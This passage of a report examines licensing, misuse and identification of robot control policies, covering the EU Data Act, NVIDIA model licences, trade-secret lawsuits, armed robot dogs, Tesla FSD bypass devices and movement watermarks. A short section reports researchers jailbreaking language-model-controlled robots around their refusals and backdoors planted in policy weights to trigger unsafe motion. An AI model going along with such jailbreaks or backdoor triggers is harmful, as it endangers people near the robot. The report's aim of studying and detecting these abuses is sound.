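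The right has limits. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2023) explains that "product data" means data the manufacturer designed to be retrievable. Joint angles in the arm's log probably qualify, while numbers that exist only inside the sealed package probably do not. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also exclude information that complex proprietary algorithms derive from the raw data. A policy owner could argue that this exclusion covers motor commands. The law firm guide *The EU Data Act* notes that a request may cover trade secrets, but the company holding the data can first insist on confidentiality measures.

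Article 4(10) bars a user from using data obtained by request to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from, or from passing the data to somebody else for that purpose. This stops the firm from using an arm's data to build a rival arm. But an imitation policy running on the same arm is software, and the recitals leave users free to develop "related services", a category that includes software a product needs for one of its functions. The restriction therefore seems to protect the robot maker better than the policy owner.

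It also applies only to data obtained by request, but the firm in variant D made its own recordings. The Data Act does not settle whether that firm may train on those recordings, so the licence and trade secret law still matter. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) describes amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, so a deployer relying on these provisions should check the current text.

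### What published licences allow

Public licence terms are easiest to find for open policies. NVIDIA alone publishes several sets, which differ considerably. Its GR00T-WholeBodyControl project provides trained models for controlling a humanoid's whole body. The project's *License* page puts the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the weights under the NVIDIA Open Model License. NVIDIA (2025) last revised that licence in October 2025, and NVIDIA (2026) has since issued a separate Open Model Agreement with looser terms. The Models Community License from NVIDIA (2025) includes terms for models that customers receive with an NVIDIA product.

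| Term | Open Model License, October 2025 | Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | Community License, models supplied with a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | No limit | No limit | Use only with the NVIDIA product |
| Permitted tasks | No list, but use must follow NVIDIA's ethics terms | No list | Use only with the NVIDIA product |
| Modification | Allowed; the user owns its changes | Allowed | Allowed, for use with the product |
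| Training on outputs | No ban; outputs are not derivative models | No ban; NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs | A model trained to imitate the original counts as a derivative |
| Termination | For removing a guardrail without a suitable replacement, or for certain lawsuits | For certain lawsuits; otherwise irrevocable | Revocable |

Under either of the two open licences, the warehouse firm could put the weights on an eleventh arm or any number more. It could probably also make the imitation copy in variant D, since neither licence forbids training on outputs. Under the Community License, the same copy would be a "Derivative Model", which the firm could use only with the NVIDIA product, so whether D is a breach can depend on that definition.

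The guardrail clause in the October 2025 licence concerns modifications like the one in variant B. A user's rights end automatically if they disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model without having a substantially similar one suited to their use. The clause covers guardrails that the model contains, so if the integrator set the arm's speed limit in separate control software, removing the limit might not breach the licence. The April 2026 agreement has no such clause. It ends if the user sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its outputs.

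Both open licences also require anyone who uses the model to cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party brings a claim over that use. This agreement is only between NVIDIA and the user, so it does not determine whom an injured driver can sue.

Restrictions on tasks more often appear in model cards. NVIDIA describes the N1.6 version of *GR00T-H*, its policy for surgical robotics, as suitable only for research and development, and directs commercial users to N1.7. A company that moved an N1.6 prototype into paid work would exceed its permission even if it left the weights unchanged. According to the announcement of *Isaac GR00T N1.7*, NVIDIA's general model for humanoids, the model's licence now allows production use.

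NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-Rheo-PickNPlace* is a policy that makes a humanoid robot move a sterilised box from a shelf to a cart. In the model card, NVIDIA calls the policy ready for commercial use but describes its intended use as simulation. Running it on a real robot in a hospital would depart from that use, which is a good reason for caution, but would not necessarily breach the licence.

### Unauthorised and unsafe

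Permission from the owner and physical safety are separate matters, as four versions of the warehouse arm show.

| | Ordinary risk | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The licence allows it** | A licensed arm that the integrator has fenced and tested | A licensed arm with its force limit set too high |
| **The licence forbids it** | An eleventh arm that the integrator has fenced and tested like the other ten | An eleventh arm at the packing bench, still at its factory speed |

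A limit on the number of arms mainly protects the owner's income, so breaking it is weak evidence of danger. Breaking a guardrail clause is stronger evidence, because the clause exists partly to prevent harm, but the danger still doesn't depend on the licence. If the firm removed a speed limit from inside a policy, it could lose its rights under NVIDIA's 2025 terms and keep them under the 2026 terms, but the arm would move just as fast either way.

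A dispute between two makers of robot arms involves complaints about both copying and safety. Demaitre (2026) reports in *German court rules in favor of Teradyne Robotics* that Teradyne's subsidiary Universal Robots accused the Chinese company Elite Robots of copying its control software. Universal Robots' technology chief, David Brandt, also told a Danish newspaper that Elite's robots let users turn off safety settings. If Brandt is right, this would be a safety concern even if Elite had written all its software itself.

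### Whether an imitation copy is stolen

The policy owner in variant D might accuse the firm of theft. The accusation rests on four premises, each open to objection.

1. *The know-how in the policy is the owner's secret.* The weights may be secret, but anyone at the packing bench can watch the arm move. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, describes a Texas case in which a company claimed the arrangement of sensors on its trucks as a secret. The company had shown the arrangement to investors, and the court remarked that sensors on a truck's exterior could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors". The policy owner can reply that nobody at the bench could collect thousands of picks' worth of exact commands, matched to the images that produced them. So the objection works against a claim to individual movements but is weaker against a claim to the whole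 collection.

2. *The recordings contain that know-how.* They also contain the firm's cartons, bench and lighting, to which the owner contributed nothing. But the commands are what make the recordings valuable for training, and the policy computed them. The recovery runs in Lu and colleagues' experiments show how much a teacher's commands can be worth to a student. This premise is fairly strong.

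3. *The firm took the know-how without permission.* A licence to run the arms is also permission to generate commands, and a careful deployer keeps records for maintenance and accident investigations. If the licence does not mention training, the owner has little to point to. If it forbids training on outputs, the breach lies in what the firm later did with the recordings. That may be hard to prove, because a firm can say it used them only to check its own model. Tishler discusses this defence for language models, and quotes Elon Musk's testimony that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice.

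4. *Taking know-how in this way is theft.* The owner still has the policy and can go on licensing it, whereas ordinary theft involves depriving somebody of property. US federal law does have a crime called theft of trade secrets, which does not require the owner to lose its copy. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the firm knowingly took a secret, and the visible movements and the firm's right to keep records would both make that difficult.

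The owner therefore has a good claim for breach of contract if the licence forbids training on outputs, and an arguable trade secret claim if the owner also took care to keep the commands confidential. Calling the copy stolen adds little to either claim. If the licence does not mention training on outputs, the firm probably did nothing unauthorised.

### A used robot, a lapsed subscription and a pirated copy

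If the firm sells one of its ten arms with a computer that holds the package, the buyer owns the hardware but may have no right to run the policy. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a company that sells a copy of a program with a permanent licence cannot stop the customer from reselling it. But a customer who resells must stop using its own copy, and cannot split off part of a licence that covers several users. A firm that sells one arm and keeps running the policy on the other nine could break both conditions. US law is usually less favourable to the buyer. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a customer under a sufficiently restrictive licence does not own its copy of a program and cannot resell it.

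Open weights are simpler to pass on. NVIDIA's 2025 Open Model License lets the seller include them with the arm if the seller also supplies the licence text and an attribution notice, but NVIDIA's Community License is non-transferable, so the buyer might need a new grant from NVIDIA. Under EU trade secret law, a buyer who lawfully acquires the arm may have more freedom than the original customer to study the policy, because the buyer never accepted a clause against reverse engineering.

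When a subscription to a robot policy lapses, the firm loses permission to run the policy, even if an offline package keeps working. US courts have long treated loading software into a computer's memory as making a copy, so the policy's owner might have a claim for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The firm still owns the robot arm, and it does not lose its rights to the arm's data just because a separate policy subscription has ended. Whether it may keep training on recordings made during the subscription depends on which licence terms continue afterwards.

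The firm's position is hardest if it paid its integrator for a genuine policy and received a pirated one. It has no contract with the owner to break, but it can still infringe copyright. Not knowing that the policy was pirated is generally no defence, although it may reduce what the firm has to pay. What the firm knew matters more in trade secret law. Tishler raises the similar case of a start-up that builds on an open model without knowing that its developer distilled it from someone else's, and finds it unclear how far the start-up must investigate the model's origin.

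Once the owner writes to the firm, the firm knows of the problem and can lose its status as an innocent user. The Trade Secrets Directive, as reproduced by EU Monitor, defines "infringing goods" broadly enough to include products whose functioning significantly benefits from a misused secret, which could cover a whole robot arm. If stopping would cause disproportionate harm, a court may let a user who acted innocently pay compensation and keep using the goods. The firm would also have a contract claim against the integrator. Whether the firm was at fault for not checking enough beforehand is a separate question.

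### Lawsuits over robot and driving technology

Tishler found no published decision that directly addresses unauthorised distillation. The recent robot and driving cases concern source code, patents, hardware and training methods, and none of those below depends on whether a robot policy's weights were copied. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies rely on trade secret claims partly because they have so few other forms of intellectual property protection.

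The Texas case that Brown describes, *CreateAI Holdings v. Bot Auto*, is the most informative about learned models. CreateAI used to develop self-driving trucks, and its former chief executive founded Bot Auto. CreateAI claimed its methods for labelling road images as trade secrets. It had used those methods to train several neural networks, while Bot Auto used a single network of a newer type that needed far less human labelling. On 15 September 2026 an appeals court found that the evidence supported the view that CreateAI's labelling conventions were of little use to Bot Auto's system. The court also relied on problems with secrecy and a lack of irreparable harm, and the appeal concerned only a trial judge's refusal of a temporary injunction. A robot policy owner might fare better with recorded actions than CreateAI did with its labels, because the recordings can train student policies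 of many designs.

Several cases began when employees changed jobs. Valeo, a car parts supplier, sued NVIDIA over parking-assistance code after a Valeo engineer moved there. midpage's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025) records that a German court convicted the engineer of trade secret theft, and that NVIDIA dismissed him and tried to undo his contributions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025), Valeo's staff had recognised their source code during a video call. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial was due.

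Tesla sued the start-up Proception in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Proception's founder, Jay Li, had led electronics work on Tesla's Optimus humanoid. The trade secret dispute was about robot hands and was settled in June 2026 (Popa, 2026).

Settlements leave open how an owner would prove that a secret ended up inside a model. A case between two language-model companies might have tested this, but in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI without leave to amend. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would next have had to show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped OpenAI's model.

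Customers like the warehouse firm can also lose such cases. Crowell & Moring's *Cummins Owes C3.ai $23 Million for Fuel Tool Trade Secret Theft* (2026) reports that a Delaware jury found that Cummins, an engine maker, had taken five trade secrets and broken its software service agreement with C3.ai, a software company it had worked with for three years. Trial code accounted for $15.3 million of the $23.3 million award. Law360's *Video Tech Co. Advances IP Suit Against Ex-Business Partner* reports that in August 2026 a New York federal judge allowed claims over a robotic camera system to proceed in another case between former partners.

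Teradyne's dispute with Elite Robots is the one most likely to affect deployers directly. In April 2026 the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction barring Elite's German subsidiary from supplying the disputed software, or robots containing it, in Germany. The court also ordered the subsidiary to disclose which customers it had supplied. Demaitre reports that Teradyne plans to act against distributors and partners that continue to offer the software. At the time of that report, the court had not set a hearing date.

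Teradyne has also sued the German subsidiary of JAKA, another Chinese robot-arm maker, over three Universal Robots patents at the Unified Patent Court's Copenhagen division. Le Fil Robotique's *Teradyne Robotics poursuit JAKA pour violation de trois brevets d'Universal Robots* (2026) reports that the case was registered on 24 August 2026 and that all three patents date back to March 2006. They should therefore expire by about March 2027. Crowe (2026) reports in *JAKA hits Teradyne Robotics back over patent dispute* that JAKA calls Teradyne's public statements about the case false and misleading and has asked a court to act against them.

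Constantin (2026) reports in *JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its ideas and website* that JoyIn, a Chinese start-up, accused OpenAI of "direct distillation" on 10 September 2026, the day JoyIn announced a model for controlling humanoids. JoyIn also said it had started a lawsuit. It alleges that OpenAI copied ideas from an essay and the design of a web page, not that OpenAI trained a model on JoyIn's robot policy. OpenAI had not responded when the article appeared, and neither The Next Web nor CNBC had verified the claims.

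## Harmful uses that the owner did not allow

A deployer can hold a valid licence and still endanger people by using a policy in a way its owner never allowed. It might give the robot a new task, move it to a new place, run the policy on a different body, loosen a safety limit, or misreport which policy is running. These changes often happen together. For example, a firm that moves a picking arm to a loading bay has changed the place and probably the task. Most of the documented cases involve legged robots and cars, since the newest policies for robot arms have reached few customers.

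### A different task

Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, distinguishes closed robots, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner with one set function, from open robots, whose users decide what they do. A robot arm running a general-purpose policy is open in this sense. Someone in the warehouse could change one sentence of a VLA's instructions so that the arm picks up bottles of drain cleaner instead of cartons. The weights and the speed limit would stay the same, but dropping an item could now burn someone instead of just denting a carton. The integrator tested the arm only with cartons, so nobody would know how often it drops bottles.

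The best-documented change of task is the arming of four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics began selling its Spot robot online in June 2020 for just under $75,000. Buyers had to agree not to arm it, according to The Star's *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US for US$75,000, with conditions* (2020). Some people armed it anyway, and Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* lists Spot among the robots that users had modified without permission and shown in videos.

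On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other organisations, including the Chinese company Unitree, published an open letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software they develop for them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The letter did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. It set no penalty for breaking the pledge and could not bind customers.

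Unitree's robots have appeared with weapons several times since the pledge, and may have done so shortly before it. The main accounts are South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, a news report carried by Newsio (2024), an investigation by the research firm Kharon, and Sun's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (2026).

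| Date | What happened | Unitree's response | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | A robot resembling Unitree's Go1 carried a rocket launcher at a Moscow arms fair | Said its products were for civilians and that it could not trace the robot; blamed resellers | South China Morning Post |
| November 2023 | US Marines armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher and tested it | None reported | Kharon |
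| May 2024 | Chinese state television showed armed Unitree robots in an exercise with Cambodia | Said it had learned of this from the internet and was thinking about how to prohibit military use | Newsio |
| April 2025 | China's military released a video of a Go2 firing a rifle | Did not answer questions | Kharon |
| July 2025 | A college in Chongqing held a military exercise with two armed Unitree robots | Said in August that third parties had made all such modifications | Sun |

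The pledge did not keep weapons off Unitree's robots, but it is harder to tell whether Unitree broke it. The company says it does not sell to China's military, and Sun thinks it "isn't really lying", because a civilian product can reach the military through state subsidies and university purchasing without the maker arranging it. But Kharon found procurement documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree promised to review intended uses, in which one customer, the North University of China, said its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Kharon does not establish whether Unitree saw them. It also quotes a RAND researcher, Austin Wang, who says that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose what it knows about military use, so we can infer little from the company's silence.

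The technical features promised in the letter would be hard to design. A rifle weighs about as much as some of the cameras and sensors that customers legitimately mount on these robots, so the robot cannot detect a weapon by its weight. The walking policy can carry a rifle without being altered, since people buy it partly to carry loads.

One company's refusal also cannot stop others from supplying armed robots. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* points out that Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the letter, had demonstrated a robot dog with a custom-built gun in 2021. Governments can penalise a maker, as the Pentagon did by adding Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The listing restricts Pentagon business connected with Unitree but does not affect robots already sold.

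### A different place

A policy can be more dangerous in a new place even if it behaves exactly as before. If the warehouse firm moves an arm from a staff-only aisle to the packing bench, visitors can walk within its reach. The new surroundings may also contain things that the training data did not, such as a driver in a reflective jacket or sunlight from an open door.

The clearest documented case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that is built on learned models and requires constant driver supervision. Regulators have approved it only in some countries, and Tesla blocks it elsewhere. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that by April 2026 sellers were offering devices for about €500 that bypassed the block.

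Tesla could respond because its cars send data back to it. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey said that the company had detected the devices remotely and removed FSD, leaving them with basic Autopilot. Some owners in China received permanent bans even though they had paid for the software. Carscoops quotes an in-car message saying the vehicle had detected an "unauthorized third-party device". Tesla also emailed owners that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using such a device, but its statement does not settle who is legally liable.

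Police in Seoul, South Korea, also acted, referring 80 people to prosecutors and seizing 21 devices, according to a 27 October report in the daily 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). Kenney's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* (2026) describes the owners as arrested, but Schock's *Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (2026) reports that police referred them without arresting anyone. The owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (roughly $15,000).

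Tesla's shutdowns worked on the cars it detected, but nobody has published how many it missed, and some of the Korean suspects had exchanged advice on keeping FSD use out of the car's records. Demand for the devices also remains. Claims Journal's *Tesla Misled South Korean Customers About Automated-Driving Tech, Consumer Group Alleges* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of the new Teslas sold in South Korea in 2025 could not legally use FSD. A consumer group accuses Tesla of marketing it to those buyers anyway. Tesla applied for certification of its China-made cars only in late October 2026. Approval would probably do more than shutdowns to end the trade in devices there.

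The Korean ban is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because FSD is legal there on US-built cars under a trade agreement that recognises American safety standards. A US-built Model X may use FSD in the same Seoul traffic where a Shanghai-built Model Y may not. Korea's transport ministry says that FSD breaks local safety rules, including one requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but that objection seems to apply to both cars. The stronger argument against the devices is that they let owners skip the certification in which Tesla would have to show that FSD works safely on the China-made models.

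An owner of a policy for robot arms could copy Tesla's response if the arms were online, but cutting off the policy while an arm is holding a heavy carton over a bench could cause the accident that the owner wanted to prevent. The package should let the arm finish its task or put down its load before stopping it.

### A different body

Suppose the firm buys a larger second-hand arm, puts the policy on it and keeps the speed limit that the integrator chose for the smaller ones. A simple model shows what may happen if the arm hits the delivery driver's wrist. Treat the wrist as a spring of stiffness k. The energy of the collision, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/2k at its greatest compression. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

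F = v√(μk)

v is the speed of the impact, and μ equals m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the moving mass of the arm and m₂ is the mass of the body part it hits. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people, uses a model of this kind to estimate contact forces. The figures below assume a speed of 0.5 metres per second, a wrist and forearm that act as a 2-kilogram mass, and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre.

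| | Arm with 12 kg of moving mass | Arm with 48 kg of moving mass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist free to move away | 131 newtons | 139 newtons |
| Wrist trapped against the bench | 346 newtons | 693 newtons |

An arm four times as heavy hits the wrist only about 6 per cent harder if the wrist can move away, because the wrist is light and gets knocked aside, but the force doubles if the bench traps it. A test in open space could therefore lead the firm to underestimate the danger of the larger arm. The calculation also leaves out the motors' force, which is likely to be greater on a larger machine.

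Arm length also affects the force of a collision. A policy often commands joint speeds, and the gripper's speed is the joint speed multiplied by the gripper's distance from the joint. At one radian per second, a gripper 0.8 metres from the joint moves at 0.8 metres per second, and a gripper on an arm twice as long moves at 1.6 metres per second. The same command on the longer arm would double every force in the table.

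The force limit can also fail if the software still uses the smaller arm's weight. Many arms detect a collision by comparing their motors' effort with the effort their own weight should require, so the software may treat ordinary lifting as a collision and keep stopping the arm. An operator could then raise the threshold to prevent these stops, and the arm might no longer react when it hits somebody.

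In the documented cases of armed robot dogs, the robot's body changed as well as its task. A gun adds weight high on the robot's back and pushes it when it fires, and a policy trained without that recoil may not keep its balance. The published accounts include no falls from this cause.

### Looser safety limits

In variant B of the warehouse case, the firm makes a licensed arm move faster by scaling up the commands that the package outputs. This affects more than the speed of each pick, because the policy selects each command to be carried out as given. Suppose that each command normally closes 80 per cent of the remaining distance to a carton. A gripper that starts 10 centimetres away is 2 centimetres away after one command and 4 millimetres away after two.

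If the firm doubles the commands, each one covers 160 per cent of the remaining distance to the carton. The gripper goes 6 centimetres past the carton, then comes back 3.6 centimetres too far, and eventually settles. If the firm triples them, the gripper goes 14 centimetres past, then 19.6 centimetres too far the other way, and swings wider each time until something stops it. A real arm has motor limits and delays that change these numbers, but a modest increase can be harmless in one installation and unstable in another.

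A faster arm also needs more room to stop. If the safety system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 17.5 centimetres before it stops. At twice that speed it travels 40 centimetres, so the line on the floor that kept the delivery driver out of reach may now be too close.

The documented cases again involve cars. Driver-assistance systems check that the driver is paying attention, because a person has to take over when the software makes a mistake. Sellers have offered devices that suppress Tesla's reminders to pay attention. These devices don't change the driving policy, but they remove the human supervision that makes its errors tolerable. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has shut down some of these products, according to Electrek. It also wrote to Tesla about "Elon Mode", a hidden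 setting that reduces or removes the reminders, because it feared that drivers would stop supervising the car properly.

Tesla's response was inconsistent. Electrek concludes that a prominent promoter of FSD used one of these devices in videos of drives without human intervention, and reports that both Tesla's official accounts and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted such material. Yet Tesla issued permanent bans for switching FSD on in unapproved countries, which Electrek considers arguably less dangerous than defeating the reminders. That seems right if the road and car are otherwise similar, since an attentive driver can correct the software whether or not the country has approved it.

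Owners of open software have fewer ways to respond. The American company comma.ai publishes openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install on a device in their cars and may modify. In its safety rules, the company tells developers of modified versions not to disable or weaken driver monitoring, and threatens to ban offenders and their users from its servers. But the software runs on the device in the car, so banned users can keep driving with it, and the threat deters only people who value the online services they would lose.

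Drone makers have faced the same problem with flight limits, which are ordinary software and not learned policies. In 2017 some owners of drones made by DJI, a Chinese company, were removing limits on height and on flights near places such as airports, and DJI issued software updates to stop the modifications it knew about. In January 2025 DJI replaced its blocks on flights in restricted areas of the United States with warnings. Pilots there no longer need to modify their drones to enter most of those areas, so a lack of tampering is weak evidence that a flight was safe.

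### A false account of the policy

A false claim about which policy a robot runs misleads the people who make decisions about the robot, though the claim itself does not change how the robot moves. Suppose the warehouse firm tells its integrator that an arm runs the licensed policy when it runs the imitation copy from variant D. The integrator might set the arm's speed using test results for the original, although the copy reacts differently when a hand enters the camera's view.

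The Korean FSD case is the nearest documented example. Some owners discussed how to keep their use of FSD out of the car's records, which would mislead a later buyer or a crash investigator about whether FSD had been driving. The promotional videos also misled viewers by showing FSD without the reminders that an ordinary driver would get. Police can punish people for the devices they find, and Tesla can withdraw the software, but neither restores a missing record.

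### Misuse and hijacking

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the robot without the deployer's consent. Unlike misuse, which the deployer chooses, a hijacking may make the deployer a victim, along with anyone the robot hurts.

The same method can be misuse or hijacking, depending on who uses it. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers jailbroke robots controlled by language models, including Unitree's Go2, getting around the models' refusals to make the robots carry out harmful actions. Other researchers manipulated robots by speaking to them. This is misuse if the warehouse manager does it to make an arm work faster, but hijacking if a passer-by does it from across the packing bench, even if the words and the arm's movement are identical.

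An outsider can also attack many robots at once. iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* describes how hackers illegally obtained management keys for a cloud service that Unitree's Go1 robots used. Unitree issued a statement on the incident, and later said it had fixed most of a further set of security faults and would release updates. Updates and warnings are the right response to a hijacking like this, which customers did nothing to cause. Cutting off a customer mainly makes sense when that customer has misused the robot. The remote connection that lets an owner stop a misused robot also creates a risk, because a thief who obtains the keys can exploit it.

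A firm that deploys a pirated policy can be a victim as well as a wrongdoer. Gong and colleagues describe how attackers can hide a backdoor in a VLA's weights and later use it to trigger unsafe movements. The firm cannot ask the policy's owner to confirm that the file is intact, so it may be giving control to someone who altered the file. Tesla similarly warned owners that the FSD devices could open their cars to attackers.

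### Injuries

None of the cases described here involves an injury traced to a robot running an unlicensed policy. Schock reports that, at the end of October 2026, Seoul police knew of no accidents caused by the FSD devices. Kharon and Sun describe armed Unitree robots in exercises and demonstrations and mention no injuries.

That is far from proof that no such injury has happened. The Korean case covers 80 people, and it is an imperfect comparison because some users of the devices elsewhere had paid Tesla for FSD and broken only its usage limits. A driver who has hidden a device has a reason not to mention it after a crash. An accident report on a warehouse arm could also record the arm's make and the injury to the driver's wrist without anyone asking which policy was running.

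## Identifying which policy a robot is running

An investigator who can read the files on the computer that controls an arm can easily recognise an exact copy of a policy. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. In variant C of the warehouse case, the package on the eleventh arm would have the same hash as the one on the other ten. But changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so a hash cannot link a fine-tuned policy to its original. A hash also does not help if the firm refuses access or replaced the file after the accident.

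For these harder cases, researchers have designed watermarks that the owner can detect with a secret key. Of three recent methods, CoNoCo puts the mark in small variations of the robot's movement, the keyed-seed method puts it in the random numbers from which a VLA builds each action chunk, and GuardVLA puts it in the weights. The mark's location largely determines what an auditor needs to see and how a dishonest deployer could remove it.

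### Earlier watermarks and fingerprints

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, described what they believed was the first watermark for such policies. They trained a policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart and regularly switched it to a secret second task during training. The secret task used cart positions and pole angles that could not occur in the balancing task, and the policy had to make the correct push in each to continue. The marked policy scored the maximum of 500 on both tasks. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 at balancing, but averaged between 1.4 and 2.8 on the secret task.

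To test a suspect robot this way, the owner has to feed it false sensor readings. In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) objected that a thief could recognise such readings and falsify the robot's responses. They instead used ordinary situations in which the choice of action hardly matters, such as when a warehouse robot can take either of two equally good routes around a post. They trained the policy to favour an unusual choice in a sequence of these situations, and later checked a suspect policy for the same preferences.

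A fingerprint requires no change to the policy. *FLARE* (2023) searches for small changes to the input that mislead a policy and its copies but not independently trained policies. This approach may be harder to apply to VLAs, because good policies for the same task tend to issue similar commands. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a conventional fingerprinting method in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the paper that introduced GuardVLA. A fine-tuned copy of the protected model scored 0.9989 for similarity and an unrelated clean model scored 0.9979, a gap too small to support an accusation of copying.

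### CoNoCo

All of these tests require someone to put chosen inputs into the suspect policy. Amir and colleagues wanted to identify a policy by watching the robot from outside. They presented CoNoCo (Colored Noise Coherency) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

CoNoCo changes the random part of the formula a = μ(o) + Σ(o)ε. Normally ε is white noise: each draw is independent of the last, and the noise is equally strong at every frequency. CoNoCo replaces ε with coloured noise, W, which is strong in one band of frequencies and weak elsewhere. The key is that band and a seed, a number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time. A filter removes most of the sequence's content outside the band, and rescaling restores the original variance.

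Each command, taken alone, therefore has the same distribution as before. Only the order of the commands differs, because the small departures from the typical action now follow a pattern that the key holder can regenerate.

To look for the pattern, the auditor estimates the robot's speed from a recording and compares it with W. The measure is coherency, which works like a correlation coefficient for a single frequency f:

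C(f) = S_WG(f) / √(S_WW(f) S_GG(f))

G is the recorded movement. S_WW and S_GG are the power of W and G at that frequency, and S_WG measures how consistently they vary together. The size of C ranges from 0 to 1. It does not change if a heavy arm responds weakly and late to its commands, as long as the arm always responds in the same way. The auditor can therefore look for the mark without knowing the arm's weight or friction.

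Other movement in the band does reduce coherency. Amir and colleagues use a standard result from signal processing:

|C|² = SINR / (SINR + 1)

SINR is the power of the mark in the recording divided by the power of everything else, including the arm's deliberate movements and camera error. Suppose a policy issues 20 commands a second, so its marking noise can cover frequencies from 0 to 10 hertz, and the owner concentrates that noise between 1 and 3 hertz. The noise then has five times as much power in that band as white noise would. If the SINR there was 0.8 with white noise, it rises to 4, which raises |C|² from 0.44 to 0.80 and |C| from 0.67 to 0.89. If the power of the arm's own movements in the band then quadruples, the SINR falls to 1 and |C| to 0.71.

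Even unrelated signals have some coherency by chance in a recording of limited length. This chance coherency would be roughly 0.1 with the 5,000 measurements typical of the main experiments, so an auditor has to compare a suspect policy's score with scores from unmarked policies.

The formula assumes the arm responds to commands the same way throughout the recording. But the arm's response changes when it lifts a heavy carton or hits something, which can reduce the score. So in the warehouse case, footage from before the accident would probably be more useful than footage of the accident itself.

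The auditor may not know exactly how fast the policy runs or when it started. The detector tries a range of speeds, stretching W to fit each one, and can use a second alignment step to find the starting time. In simulation, detection on recordings that began late stayed nearly perfect with the second step but quickly failed without it.

### What a camera can recover

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on RoboMaster robots, small wheeled machines that drove to random targets. They made 40 runs with the mark and 40 without it, each lasting 50 seconds. CoNoCo was among the best of four methods at separating marked from unmarked runs, and the mark did not noticeably affect driving. A mark made of several plain sine waves was also easy to detect, but it tended to show up even when the auditor used the wrong key, so it would be useless for telling owners apart.

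The evidence is weaker for ordinary security footage. Amir and colleagues state on the project's website that the real-robot test used only motion capture, a system of several cameras that tracks position precisely. They tested single-camera video only in simulation, where detection was almost perfect over 100 runs per task. Forty unmarked runs are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if none of the 40 had triggered the detector, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent.

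The method works fairly well from an awkward camera angle. Amir and colleagues recalculated how the RoboMaster recordings would look from tilted viewpoints, and accuracy fell only when the tilt exceeded 60 degrees in both directions. Detection also worked with 200 measurements missing at random, which was 20 per cent of the data in two simulated tasks and 5 per cent in a third. But the cameras in the experiments never moved and always had a full view of the robot. At a packing bench, a stack of cartons or the driver's back could hide the gripper for seconds at a time, and Amir and colleagues acknowledge they have not solved this problem.

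CoNoCo also needs a separate random term in the commands, which deterministic policies and VLAs lack. An owner could add noise, as Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) did with several deterministic controllers in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*. The noise had no detectable effect on two simulated tasks, but in simulated football it reduced the scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.88. Shaping the noise into a signal did not reduce the rate further, which was 0.90.

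Chang and colleagues also used the noise to send messages. They assigned a different noise pattern to each symbol, and the auditor picked the pattern that best matched the robot's movement. Four RoboMasters each sent two bits in ten seconds, and the auditor recovered all eight bits from motion capture in each of 20 runs. With the wrong key, the auditor identified 24.8 per cent of symbols, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

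Four bits could give each of the warehouse's ten licensed arms its own number, but a copied package would transmit the number of the arm it came from. The messages also carry no date, so a firm could give an investigator old footage of a licensed arm, and the message in it would still be valid. Chang and colleagues suggest changing the patterns over time to prevent this.

### The keyed-seed method

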